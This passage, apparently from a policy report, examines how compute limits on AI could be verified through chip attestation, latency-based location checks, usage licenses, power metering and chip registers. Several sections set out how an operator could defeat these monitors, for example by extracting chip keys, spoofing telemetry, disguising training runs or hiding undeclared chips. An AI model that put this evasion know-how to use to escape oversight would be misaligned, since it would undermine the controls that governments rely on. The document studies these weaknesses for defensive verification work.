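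Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that two countries could test each other's models in an environment that runs only code both have approved, without either seeing the other's secrets. To show that the tested model was the one in actual use, they would compare its code and weights with those running elsewhere. This comparison would also help count instances, because the model largely determines how many fit on a rack.

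A GPU's own report covers the chip's identity, low-level software and security settings, but not the model's weights, which are loaded later as data. For a report to identify the model, an approved program in the protected area has to hash the weights while loading them and include the result. The verifier also has to know that no other program is using the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, lists this as an open problem. Even with trustworthy system software, a verifier would have to establish what code is running and where the model and data are, and the operator might be disguising them.

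If researchers solved that problem, an approved serving program could count its active contexts every minute and have the hardware sign the number. This would be the most direct way to get a count of instances from attestation. But inspectors would have to review the whole serving program, and every update would need a new approval because it would change the program's measurements. Operators may update this software almost daily.

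Confidential computing could also restrict which chips can run a model. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every copy of a deployed model, because the verifier has to know about all the inference. They see more promise in keeping the weights inside a data center and monitoring it closely. A developer that rents foreign chips could encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to chips that pass attestation. Its log of released keys would then list every chip able to run the model, as long as the protection held. This works only against a dishonest host, because a dishonest developer already has the unencrypted weights and can load them anywhere.

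### Locating a chip by signal delay

To check where a chip is, a verifier can send it a challenge from a server at a known place and time the signed answer. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them traveling in each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km:

maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2).

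The chip is usually much closer than this bound, since cables follow indirect routes and the network and signing add delay. Each millisecond of delay that the verifier can't account for adds 100 km to the bound.

An operator can make its chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but it can't make the chip seem nearer if only that chip can produce the signature. For example, Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip through fiber takes at least 26 milliseconds. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Shenzhen. A chip that answers in 30 milliseconds could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a slow connection. Honest operators therefore need a nearby server to show where their chips are, and timing from several servers narrows the area further. A cautious verifier would also allow for microwave links, which carry signals at about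 300 km per millisecond and raise the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond answer from 1,000 km to 1,500 km.

Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects this method to locate chips at the country level. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says it has already been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s. Some operators have their own reasons to want it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to protect its TPUs from theft.

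Country-level accuracy is enough to assign a rack to a country's total, but not to distinguish two data centers in the same city. It also doesn't show what the chip is doing.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence includes a location check of this kind. The service became generally available in May at no cost, and it relies on a small program on the server hosting the GPUs, which sends data to Nvidia's cloud (Converge Digest, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service uses this data and the communication delay to judge whether chips are at authorized sites. PC Guide reports that the estimate is about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address.

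The service was originally optional. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the service covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that its staff would continue to check shipped products at customers' sites. A hundred thousand GPUs would fill about 1,390 racks of 72, slightly more than the 1,250 racks of the example operator with one million instances. The GB200 and GB300 racks that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025 hold about 3.5 million GPUs.

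Foreign cloud companies may accept the requirement fairly readily. The US Commerce Department issued rules in November that require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. An executive at one supplier with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the firm would install the tool if this helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

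### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for exported chips. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Part of its appeal, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has too few resources to follow smugglers through supply chains that cross many countries.

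The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the act in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first backed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders might release the text that week. As of December 5, the act was not yet law.

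The Chip Security Act's wording leaves a lot to the Commerce Department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible mechanisms: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, or signals from the chips. The attestations would be only a company's word, which is much weaker evidence than a report signed by a chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that one mechanism is enough to comply. The committee's version also calls for "periodic" inspections, but Rehman would want random ones, because an operator that knows the date can move chips beforehand. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

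The industry has given mixed signals about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act and a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to questions about this account. Its November announcement suggests that at least basic tracking is feasible.

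The act would help somewhat in verifying a limit on instances, by making chips abroad easier to list. The committee's version covers chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries, so it would leave out chips in the United States, where a limit on American operators would matter most. It also doesn't require anyone to report what the chips are running.

### Meters and expiring licenses

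A usage meter would be a counter in the chip that goes up as the chip works and never goes down. Fleet Intelligence already monitors GPU usage, but mainly to help owners keep their machines running, and the figures pass through a program on the owner's server. A verifier would want the chip to sign the total together with a fresh challenge. The chip would also have to store the counter in memory that survives a restart and that the owner can't reset.

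A chip with such a meter could enforce a limit on its use as well as report that use. The regulator would send a signed license naming the chip and an amount of work. The chip would check the signature, do that amount of work, and then stop or slow down until a new license arrived. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes licenses of this kind for inference. Licensing an amount of work is easier to secure than licensing a period of time, because the chip doesn't need a clock that its owner can't change.

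Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster planned a simpler measure, a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up without a valid export license. The license requirement would control whether a chip may operate, but not how much work it may do.

Licenses have an advantage over inspections because they don't depend on catching anyone. If negotiators allowed an operator 88 racks and licensed only the chips in those racks, it couldn't switch on another 20. But anyone who issues the licenses or steals the signing key can shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If a license needed signatures from both governments and a third party, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing to sign, but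 no single government could do so if two of the three signatures were enough.

### Devices attached to the chip

A separate monitoring device can be added to some chips already in use, whereas new chip features only apply to future chips. The best-known proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor that works beside an accelerator and carries out agreed rules. Scher and Thiergart write that it might save snapshots of the accelerator's memory or control which other chips the accelerator can connect to. An enclosure around the hardware could destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

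Controlling connections, like Plan A's network limits, would hamper training but hardly restrict the number of instances.

Memory snapshots are more useful for counting. On a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6, 800 contexts of 8,000 tokens each take up about 224 gigabytes, and 2,400 take up about 672. A device that could read the memory, and was programmed with how the serving software arranges it, could distinguish 800 contexts from 2,400. It would still miss waiting agents whose contexts the software had moved off the chips.

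Baker and colleagues divide attached devices into network taps (including FlexHEGs) and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. Both kinds could work with existing chips, though the strongest taps would require redesigned hardware around the chip. Both sides could examine the devices before installing them. The paper proposes using taps and sensors alongside security features in the chips, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each of these six methods is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that an operator that defeated one would still have to defeat the rest.

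### How an operator could defeat the hardware

Commercial security features mostly protect a customer's data from other customers, hackers and cloud company staff. Verification needs protection against the chip's owner, who can keep the chip in a laboratory for months and may have a government's resources.

Scher and Thiergart call protecting the chip's secret key the main security issue for location checks. An operator that extracted a key could put it in a small computer beside the verifier's server. That computer would answer every challenge on time while the real chip ran somewhere else. The operator could also sign false measurements or a false total, and the signature would still look valid to the verifier. Giving each chip its own key limits the damage, because the operator would have to extract 5,400 keys to misreport the 75 racks in the earlier auditing example, unless it found a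 weakness that worked on every chip of the same design.

An owner with physical access can also interfere with the hardware around the key without extracting it. For example, it could try to read or change data passing between chips, or disable the parts that detect intrusion. Tamper-resistant enclosures make this harder, and inspectors can look for broken seals, but the enclosures must still let technicians replace failed parts.

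Fleet Intelligence is easier to attack through the program on the owner's server. An owner could try to alter the data that program sends, and the change would be detectable only if the chip itself had signed the data.

Some governments will distrust the chip's maker as well. Nvidia writes the low-level software, issues the keys, publishes the correct measurements and runs the service that compares them. A hidden flaw in any of these, deliberate or accidental, could make false reports look genuine. China would have reason to worry about American access through such a flaw, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese accelerators. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for this approach. They want researchers to develop a way of scanning a finished chip and comparing its layout with the code that specifies its circuits. As with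 replay, a random sample of a few hundred chips would probably be enough to catch a maker that had secretly changed 1% of them. Scanning wouldn't reveal a weakness in the original design, so the paper also calls for the security components to have open designs that many experts have examined.

A verifier can challenge only the chips it knows about. The maker's sales list is the natural starting point for a register, but even a government may not get a complete one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress's Jensen Huang Hearings* reports that Nvidia gave the US Commerce Department an incomplete account of the chips it sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm at the center of a smuggling controversy.

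Support for older chips is also incomplete. Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, it provides attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Baker and colleagues warn that states might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

This gap may be smaller when counted in instances than in chips. Based on the Artificial Analysis test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, ten thousand H200s could run only about as many agents as three and a half GB300 racks. The comparison applies to one very large model, and old chips are much better at running small models.

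### What experts think would survive a state

Published assessments of current hardware are fairly pessimistic. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that minimal versions of confidential computing for checking models would probably be available soon, but that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They expected most of the verification methods in their report to need years of research, but thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. That estimate excludes the time to manufacture and install enough devices for millions of chips.

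Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, reached a similar view in 2025. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, and they think features built into chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method. But they expect operators to be able to get around both built-in features and attached devices until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. They note that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined attackers.

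In the two years since the first of these reports, there has been more progress in deploying this hardware than in proving it secure. Nvidia now has a product with attestation and location checks, and it will require some customers to use them. It designed these features to find smuggled chips and keep data centers running properly. They could catch a reseller that ships a few hundred GPUs to the wrong country, but they provide only weak evidence if a government is willing to take chips apart to defeat them.

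Physical inspection is more dependable for now. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could immediately start counting chips in data centers and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Chip signatures would still save time, because an inspector could match thousands of machines to a register without checking serial numbers by hand.

### Why a signed total is not a count

Even a perfect meter would measure work, which leaves the verifier with the same gap as a verified total of tokens. Let W be the total operations that a rack reports over t seconds. If each token takes w operations and each instance produces r tokens per second, then

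average number of instances = W ÷ (w × r × t).

The meter supplies W, and the verifier knows t. Both w and r depend on how the operator uses the rack. The table shows four ways to reach the same daily total of about 1.5 × 10^20 operations on one GB200 rack. It counts only the tokens that instances write.

| Model | Tokens per second for each instance | Hours in use | Instances at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
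| Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 24 | 800 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 24 | 280 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 8 | 2,400 |
| A model using a third as many weights per token | 35 | 24 | 2,400 |

Differences in input length would widen the range further.

The total can still reveal work that the operator left out of its log. If the log accounts for 1.5 × 10^20 operations but the chips' signed total is 5 × 10^20, something else was running. Replaying the logged work would not be enough to detect it. The verifier would have to allow for operations that never become output, such as those for tokens that a large model rejects during speculative decoding, and an operator could exaggerate these to explain a gap.

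Reading the meter every minute would rule out the eight-hour case, and attesting the model would rule out the smaller model. The two remaining cases, 800 slow instances and 280 fast ones, would produce the same meter readings. To distinguish them, the verifier would need either an attested serving program that counts contexts or a memory snapshot showing whether the contexts take up 224 gigabytes or 78.

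## Measuring electricity and power draw

An owner who extracts a chip's secret key can make the chip report any amount of work. An electricity meter is harder to falsify if the verifier owns it, seals it and attaches it to the cable outside the rack. Every calculation uses energy, so the electricity passing through the cable limits how much work the chips can have done.

A verifier can add up a whole facility's energy use to estimate how many chips were working and how many tokens they could have produced. It can also measure a single chip's current many times a second and infer from the changes what kind of work the chip is running.

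### From the meter to the chips

A facility's meter also counts the electricity used for cooling and lighting and lost in the wiring, so the verifier has to subtract these. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives most of the necessary figures. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, but it rates a server with eight of them at 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip, because the server also powers ordinary processors, memory and fans. Jobs typically draw about 80% of the server's rating, or about 1 kilowatt per chip. For small sites with ordinary air conditioning, Parshall adds another 30% to 110% for cooling. A large liquid-cooled hall should need less.

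Suppose a facility draws 100 megawatts and its overhead adds 25% to what the servers use. The servers then get 80 megawatts (100 ÷ 1.25), enough for 80,000 H100s. The site might instead use the 72-chip GB200 racks from the earlier examples. Parshall lists the rating of a four-chip GB200 server as just over 6 kilowatts, so 72 chips would draw about 108 kilowatts at full rating and 86 at 80% of it. Assuming 100 kilowatts per rack, the site can run 800 racks.

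The meter itself adds little error. Parshall lists common accuracy classes of 0.1% to 0.5% for billing meters, and at 80 megawatts that error equals the power draw of one to four racks. Error in the overhead estimate matters much more. If the overhead were really 15%, 87 megawatts would reach the servers, enough for another 70 racks. Verifiers can avoid this problem by metering the cables that feed the racks as well as the supply to the building.

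Electricity readings are most useful for racks that should be off. In the earlier auditing example, an operator could hide 280,000 instances on 350 racks that it had reported as idle. Those racks would draw about 35 megawatts, too much to pass off as meter error. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes that when other methods can't establish what chips are doing, inspectors switch them off and keep checking that they stay off. An idle rack still draws some power if it is left on, so the evidence is much clearer if the operator shuts it down.

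### From energy to tokens

The next step is another division:

tokens = energy available to the chips ÷ energy per token.

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) applies this to the whole United States. At its mid-range figure of 1.8 joules per output token (a joule is one watt for one second), the 326 terawatt-hours that American AI might use in 2028 would produce about 650 quadrillion tokens. The paper's full range is 0.36 to 7.2 joules per token, depending on model size, so the same electricity could produce five times as many tokens or a quarter as many.

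A given model's energy per token also depends on how the operator runs it. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports measurements on H100 and H200 chips in which larger batches and longer replies could lower the energy per token while raising the energy of the whole request. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026), which covers the writing stage on two newer chips, explains the energy per token by how much data the chip has to read and how long it takes.

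Published figures for energy per token also differ in which hardware they include. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* counts only the energy of the GPU board. An H100 server's rated power is 1.8 times that of its GPUs alone, so a verifier who divided a site's server energy by a board-only figure could overestimate the number of tokens by up to 80%.

Some energy figures leave out the energy used to read the input. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates 0.37 joules per output token and 0.45 joules per input token for a model with 120 billion parameters. At those rates, a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would use about 4 joules per output token, more than ten times the output figure alone. But the input figure assumes short prompts, so it may not hold for a prompt this long.

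### What 100 megawatts could run

The racks described earlier provide three more estimates. At 100 kilowatts per rack, Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 implies 0.25 joules per output token, and SemiAnalysis' tests at low speeds imply about 1 joule. Both include the energy used to read 8,000 input tokens per request. NVIDIA's result of 61,400 agents per megawatt, each at 30 tokens per second, implies 0.54 joules per token. It also implies about 940 watts per chip, less than the 1,300-watt limit that *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* gives for a GB300, so NVIDIA's megawatt probably excludes cooling and perhaps part of the server.

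For comparison, *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy cost of inference, puts older hardware and software at 3 to 4 joules per token, based on measurements of models with around 65 billion parameters.

Each instance count in the table is 80 megawatts, or 80 million joules per second, divided by the energy per token and then by 35 tokens per second per instance.

| Basis of the estimate | Joules per output token | Million tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
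|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on GB200, modeled | 0.25 | 320 | 9.1 million |
| 120-billion-parameter model, calculated, output only | 0.37 | 214 | 6.1 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300, NVIDIA's test | 0.54 | 147 | 4.2 million |
| Kimi on GB200, SemiAnalysis' tests | 1.0 | 81 | 2.3 million |
| Mid-range figure in *Photons = Tokens* | 1.8 | 44 | 1.3 million |
| 65-billion-parameter models, older measurements | 3.5 | 23 | 650,000 |

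The highest count is 14 times the lowest, although every row has the same meter reading and speed. The range is wider if the speed can vary too. In SemiAnalysis' tests at 103 tokens per second, a rack ran only about 120 instances, which would make 96,000 for the whole site. A verifier who knew only that a facility used 100 megawatts could therefore put the count anywhere from about 100,000 to 9 million.

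Estimates of human-worker equivalents would be even less certain. The essay *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* originally assumed about 140 million tokens for a day of human work. Its author cut that to around 10 million after a reader pointed out data from real agents.

The estimate improves a lot if the operator declares what it is running. *TokenJoule* (2026) introduces a program that predicts energy use from the model, the hardware and the settings. Its average error was 3.4% for inference on single A100 chips, 6.8% when a model was split across chips in an eight-chip server, and 9.5% on measurements published by other researchers. If the error on newer racks were about 7%, a verifier could compare the declared work with the meter to within about 56 racks out of 800. Errors may be larger for less familiar combinations of model, hardware and settings. *Typical-query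 energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast chips will serve large open-weight models. In 13 held-out tests on H200s, its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.6.

A verifier would also want to compare the load hour by hour. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) records the power draw of H100s every tenth of a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, and builds a model that scales the recordings up to a whole data center. The model is intended for planning electricity supply, but a verifier could use the same approach to predict the load that a declared schedule should produce.

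### Matching energy, wrong count

Even a perfect match between predicted and metered energy doesn't confirm the number of instances. In SemiAnalysis' tests, a rack produced 101,000 tokens per second whether it ran 2,800 instances at 36 tokens per second each or 4,300 at 23. The rack does nearly the same work in both cases, so its power draw should be about the same. Across 800 racks, the operator could declare 2.2 million instances and run 3.4 million, and both the energy and the token total would match. An operator could also swap the declared model for one that needs a third as much energy per token and run three times as many instances at the same speed.

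A dishonest operator could hide extra computation as well. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much. Their argument starts from the fact that the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, the location of the data and the chip's voltage. A verifier has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, so the hidden work can use whatever energy lies between a cheap and an expensive version of the declared work:

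hidden operations ≤ [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + slack in the overhead] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation.

If honest operations use between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy each, for example, a verifier must allow 100 units for 100 declared operations. An operator that used only 80 units on them would have 20 left, enough for 25 hidden operations at 0.8 each. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free on the chips.

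From measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues conclude that a power reading alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips run faster in some number formats than in the declared one. This worst case assumes that everything favors the cheater at once. A schedule they designed to use the same energy as honest work hid at least 41%. The worst-case bound falls to 5.9% with the strictest additional checks, which include re-running the declared work at the clock speed and voltage the verifier observed.

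If the 5.9% also held for the 800-rack site, the hidden work could fill about 47 racks. That is 38,000 instances at 800 per rack, or 137,000 at the density in SemiAnalysis' tests. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, so a verifier would still need replay or a similar method to check that the work was done.

### Private power, other loads and newer chips

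A data center with its own gas turbines or solar panels can use far more electricity than it buys. The verifier therefore has to meter every source, including any batteries, and check that the total equals what goes to the racks, the cooling and everything else. Parshall calls this an energy balance and gives the example of two meters on either side of a transformer on the Caltech campus, which agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. At a 100-megawatt site, a 0.02% mismatch would be 20 kilowatts, less than a single rack draws.

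Power companies and regulators also keep records of private generation. Parshall notes that American plants report their output monthly and that grid operators meter any electricity a site sells. A factory that diverted its own power to chips would leave a gap in those figures. These records are less useful for a generator that is not connected to the grid, a case Parshall does not address.

Many data centers also run ordinary websites, databases and scientific simulations. If an operator falsely attributed 5 of the 80 megawatts to such work, it could conceal 50 racks, or 40,000 instances at 800 per rack. The obvious remedy is to meter the AI halls separately and occasionally inspect the other halls to make sure they contain what the operator says they do.

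Newer chips cause a different problem because they let an operator run more instances without using more electricity or lying about its energy use. By Parshall's figures, 80 megawatts would run 80,000 H100s or, at 100 kilowatts per rack, enough GB200s to equal about 130,000 H100s. The gain in instances can be much larger. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro tests, a GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as an H200, or about 22 times as many per watt, given power limits of 1,300 watts for the GB300 and 700 for the H200. Negotiators would have to combine an energy limit with an inventory of chips, and lower the limit whenever operators upgraded.

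### What energy-reporting rules require

Since 2024, the European Union's Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year to a common database. Five racks drawing 100 kilowatts each would meet that threshold. The sites must report their total energy use and the part that goes to computing equipment, so a verifier with access to the database could calculate the overhead instead of assuming 25%.

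The regulation doesn't require data centers to report how many AI accelerators they have, which models they run, or how many tokens or instances they serve. It exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. The public sees only aggregated figures. A temporary breach of a limit on simultaneous instances can't be detected from an annual total.

The rule would still be a useful base for an agreement on AI instances, since operators already have to meter their computing equipment separately. Negotiators would need to add requirements for frequent readings, counts of each type of chip, and access for foreign inspectors.

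### Recognizing training at the facility's meter

The calculation for the 100-megawatt site assumed that every rack was running inference. A verifier can check this by measuring how the site's power draw changes from moment to moment. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together for part of each step and then draw less power while they exchange results, in a cycle that takes about a second. Inference has no such shared cycle, because batches on different racks aren't synchronized and the requests in each batch keep changing.

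Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, test whether this rhythm is detectable in an entire facility's power draw. The rhythm drifts, for instance when a hot chip slows all the others, so looking for one fixed frequency doesn't work. They divide a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, calculate how strong each frequency is in each piece, and search for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. Astronomers use the same technique to look for faint gravitational waves.

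The method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, and it raised false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. According to Parshall, about 85% of American commercial meters are smart meters, but they record only every 15 minutes or hour, so verifiers would have to install their own meters.

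Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding training, and only one had much success. In its strongest form, it concealed up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the verifier still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model.

All the power readings in the study came from a simulation. The training part is based on published measurements, but nobody has checked the inference part against a real data center. The method also responds to any steady rhythm of the right kind, so a bulk inference job that processes documents in regular waves could trigger it. Large batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, and some operators may install them anyway to protect the grid.

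A facility's meter is much less promising for counting instances. Training stands out because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. When groups of chips run independently, their fluctuations partly cancel, and the combined fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of groups. With 800 racks running separately, the combined fluctuation would be only about 28 times that of one rack, while the steady load would be 800 times as large. It would be very hard to tell from the facility's total how many contexts one rack was serving.

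### Recognizing work on a single chip

Measurements closer to the chip contain more detail. Nvidia GPUs already report their power, temperature, memory use and other quantities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised workloads when it had not been trained on examples of the disguise. These figures hold only if the readings are genuine, and the readings currently pass through software that the operator controls.

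An outside sensor avoids that dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

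They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at that weakness raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

Both studies needed labeled examples of training, and an operator might invent a new kind that no verifier has recorded. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published by Tom Kimpson in November 2026, instead uses recordings of only the work that the operator has declared. The verifier fits a model to those recordings and raises an alarm whenever the current looks different.

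Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of supply current while a GPU was idle, training or running inference. A model fitted only to data from idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised by five evasion strategies. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

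If that false-alarm rate held for each of the 57,600 chips in the 100-megawatt example, the site would produce about 6,500 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish the rate, but a verifier would need to reduce the number of false alarms. It could monitor a random sample of chips, or respond only when many chips in a rack triggered alarms together, since training a large model occupies many chips at once.

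The quality of the reference recording matters even more. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of declared idle time, so the mistake was obvious. A corrupted recording is more dangerous because the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm on the declared work. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording supposedly permitted work, the monitor will treat training as normal. A verifier could make the recording on a machine it controls, with software it has inspected, but it would first have to show that a recording from one chip works for another.

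Kimpson didn't test whether measuring the current could show how many instances a chip was serving, or distinguish one model's inference from another's. An operator that replaced a declared model with a smaller one, or tripled the number of contexts, would still be running inference, so detecting inference alone wouldn't expose either change.

Some evidence suggests that power draw can help identify models. *Energon* (2025) reports that language models with different numbers of layers and other internal parts produced visibly different power traces on a data-center GPU. If this also worked for the much larger models that run across a whole rack, a verifier could choose the right row of the 100-megawatt table, but would still have to find out how many contexts shared each rack.

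### Could the current reveal the count?

Every context takes up memory, but the memory reading in a chip's own telemetry usually doesn't reveal how many contexts the chip is holding. Serving programs such as vLLM normally reserve most of the chip's free memory when they start, so the reading stays the same whether contexts fill that space or leave it nearly empty.

The timing of the current may be more useful. Each pass through the model adds a token to every context, so a probe that could pick out individual passes would show how fast each instance was running. For a rack that produced 28,000 tokens per second, 35 passes per second would mean 800 instances, and 100 passes per second would mean 280. The chip's usage meter gave identical readings in those two cases.

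None of the experiments above tried this, and it may not work in practice. Speculative decoding can add several tokens per pass, and the chips repeatedly pause generation to process new requests. Slow passes could also be hard to record, since the probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used can't detect signals much below 34 cycles a second. A first test would need only one rack, a suitable probe and a known number of instances.

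## Finding undeclared chips and data centers

A current probe is useful only on a chip that the verifier has found. Usage logs, replay, signed reports and electricity meters have the same limitation, because they all describe hardware that the operator has declared. For everything else, the arithmetic is short:

undeclared instances = undeclared chips × instances per chip.

Suppose the operator that truthfully declares one million instances on 1,250 racks, which hold 90,000 chips, also keeps 9,000 chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about. At the declared density of 800 instances per rack, the hidden chips could run 100,000 more instances. At the highest modeled density, 11,400 per rack, they could run about 1.4 million, and nobody is checking the density there. Replaying every request at the declared sites would not reduce this error.

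The number of agents the 9,000 chips could run also depends on the kind of chip. By the agent test described earlier, they could run about 520,000 agents if they were in GB300 racks, but only about 13,000 if they were H200s.

### Keeping a register of chips

The cheapest way to look for missing chips is on paper. For one country over one year,

missing chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − destroyed chips − declared holdings.

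Suppose a country starts the year with 1.5 million accelerators, makes 300,000, imports 400,000, exports 100,000 and destroys 60,000 in front of inspectors. It should end the year with 2.04 million. If owners declare only 2 million, 40,000 are missing, enough to run about 440,000 instances at 800 per rack.

Totals alone are easy to manipulate. An operator could have the same thousand chips counted twice by moving them from one hall to the next ahead of the inspectors. If inspectors record serial numbers, the same numbers will turn up in both halls. Serial numbers also allow a chain of custody. Each time a chip changes hands, the seller and the buyer both report its number, and the last owner on record has to produce the chip or explain what happened to it.

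Inspectors can check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If 2% of the chips on the register are no longer where they should be, checking 150 gives a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. But this can't reveal chips that were never registered, so the count has to begin at the factory. Making the world's AI chips takes fewer than 20 fabrication plants, according to Scher and Thiergart.

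Countries have stationed inspectors at each other's factories before. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty Americans spent thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, watching every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so watching the trucks wouldn't be enough, and inspectors would have to count chips inside the plant.

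A chip plant could hide chips by understating its yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. If it processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 chips each and reports that 60% work when the true figure is 65%, it can keep 30,000 chips off the register. Inspectors could prevent this by counting the rejects and watching the plant destroy them.

### Tracking chips or looking for buildings

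Many proposals for governing AI hardware focus on data centers because the chips are there. Scher and Thiergart think a verifier facing a determined state should rely mainly on tracking the chips themselves, and Scher and colleagues also base their draft treaty on chip tracking.

Scher and Thiergart argue that a medium-sized data center is easy to hide. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. By one estimate, about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a state could put the chips inside an existing one. Scher and Thiergart also point to the US Navy's hundred or more reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They cite an estimate that the amount of computing chips can do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, 6 megawatts would support about ten times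 as much computing after five years.

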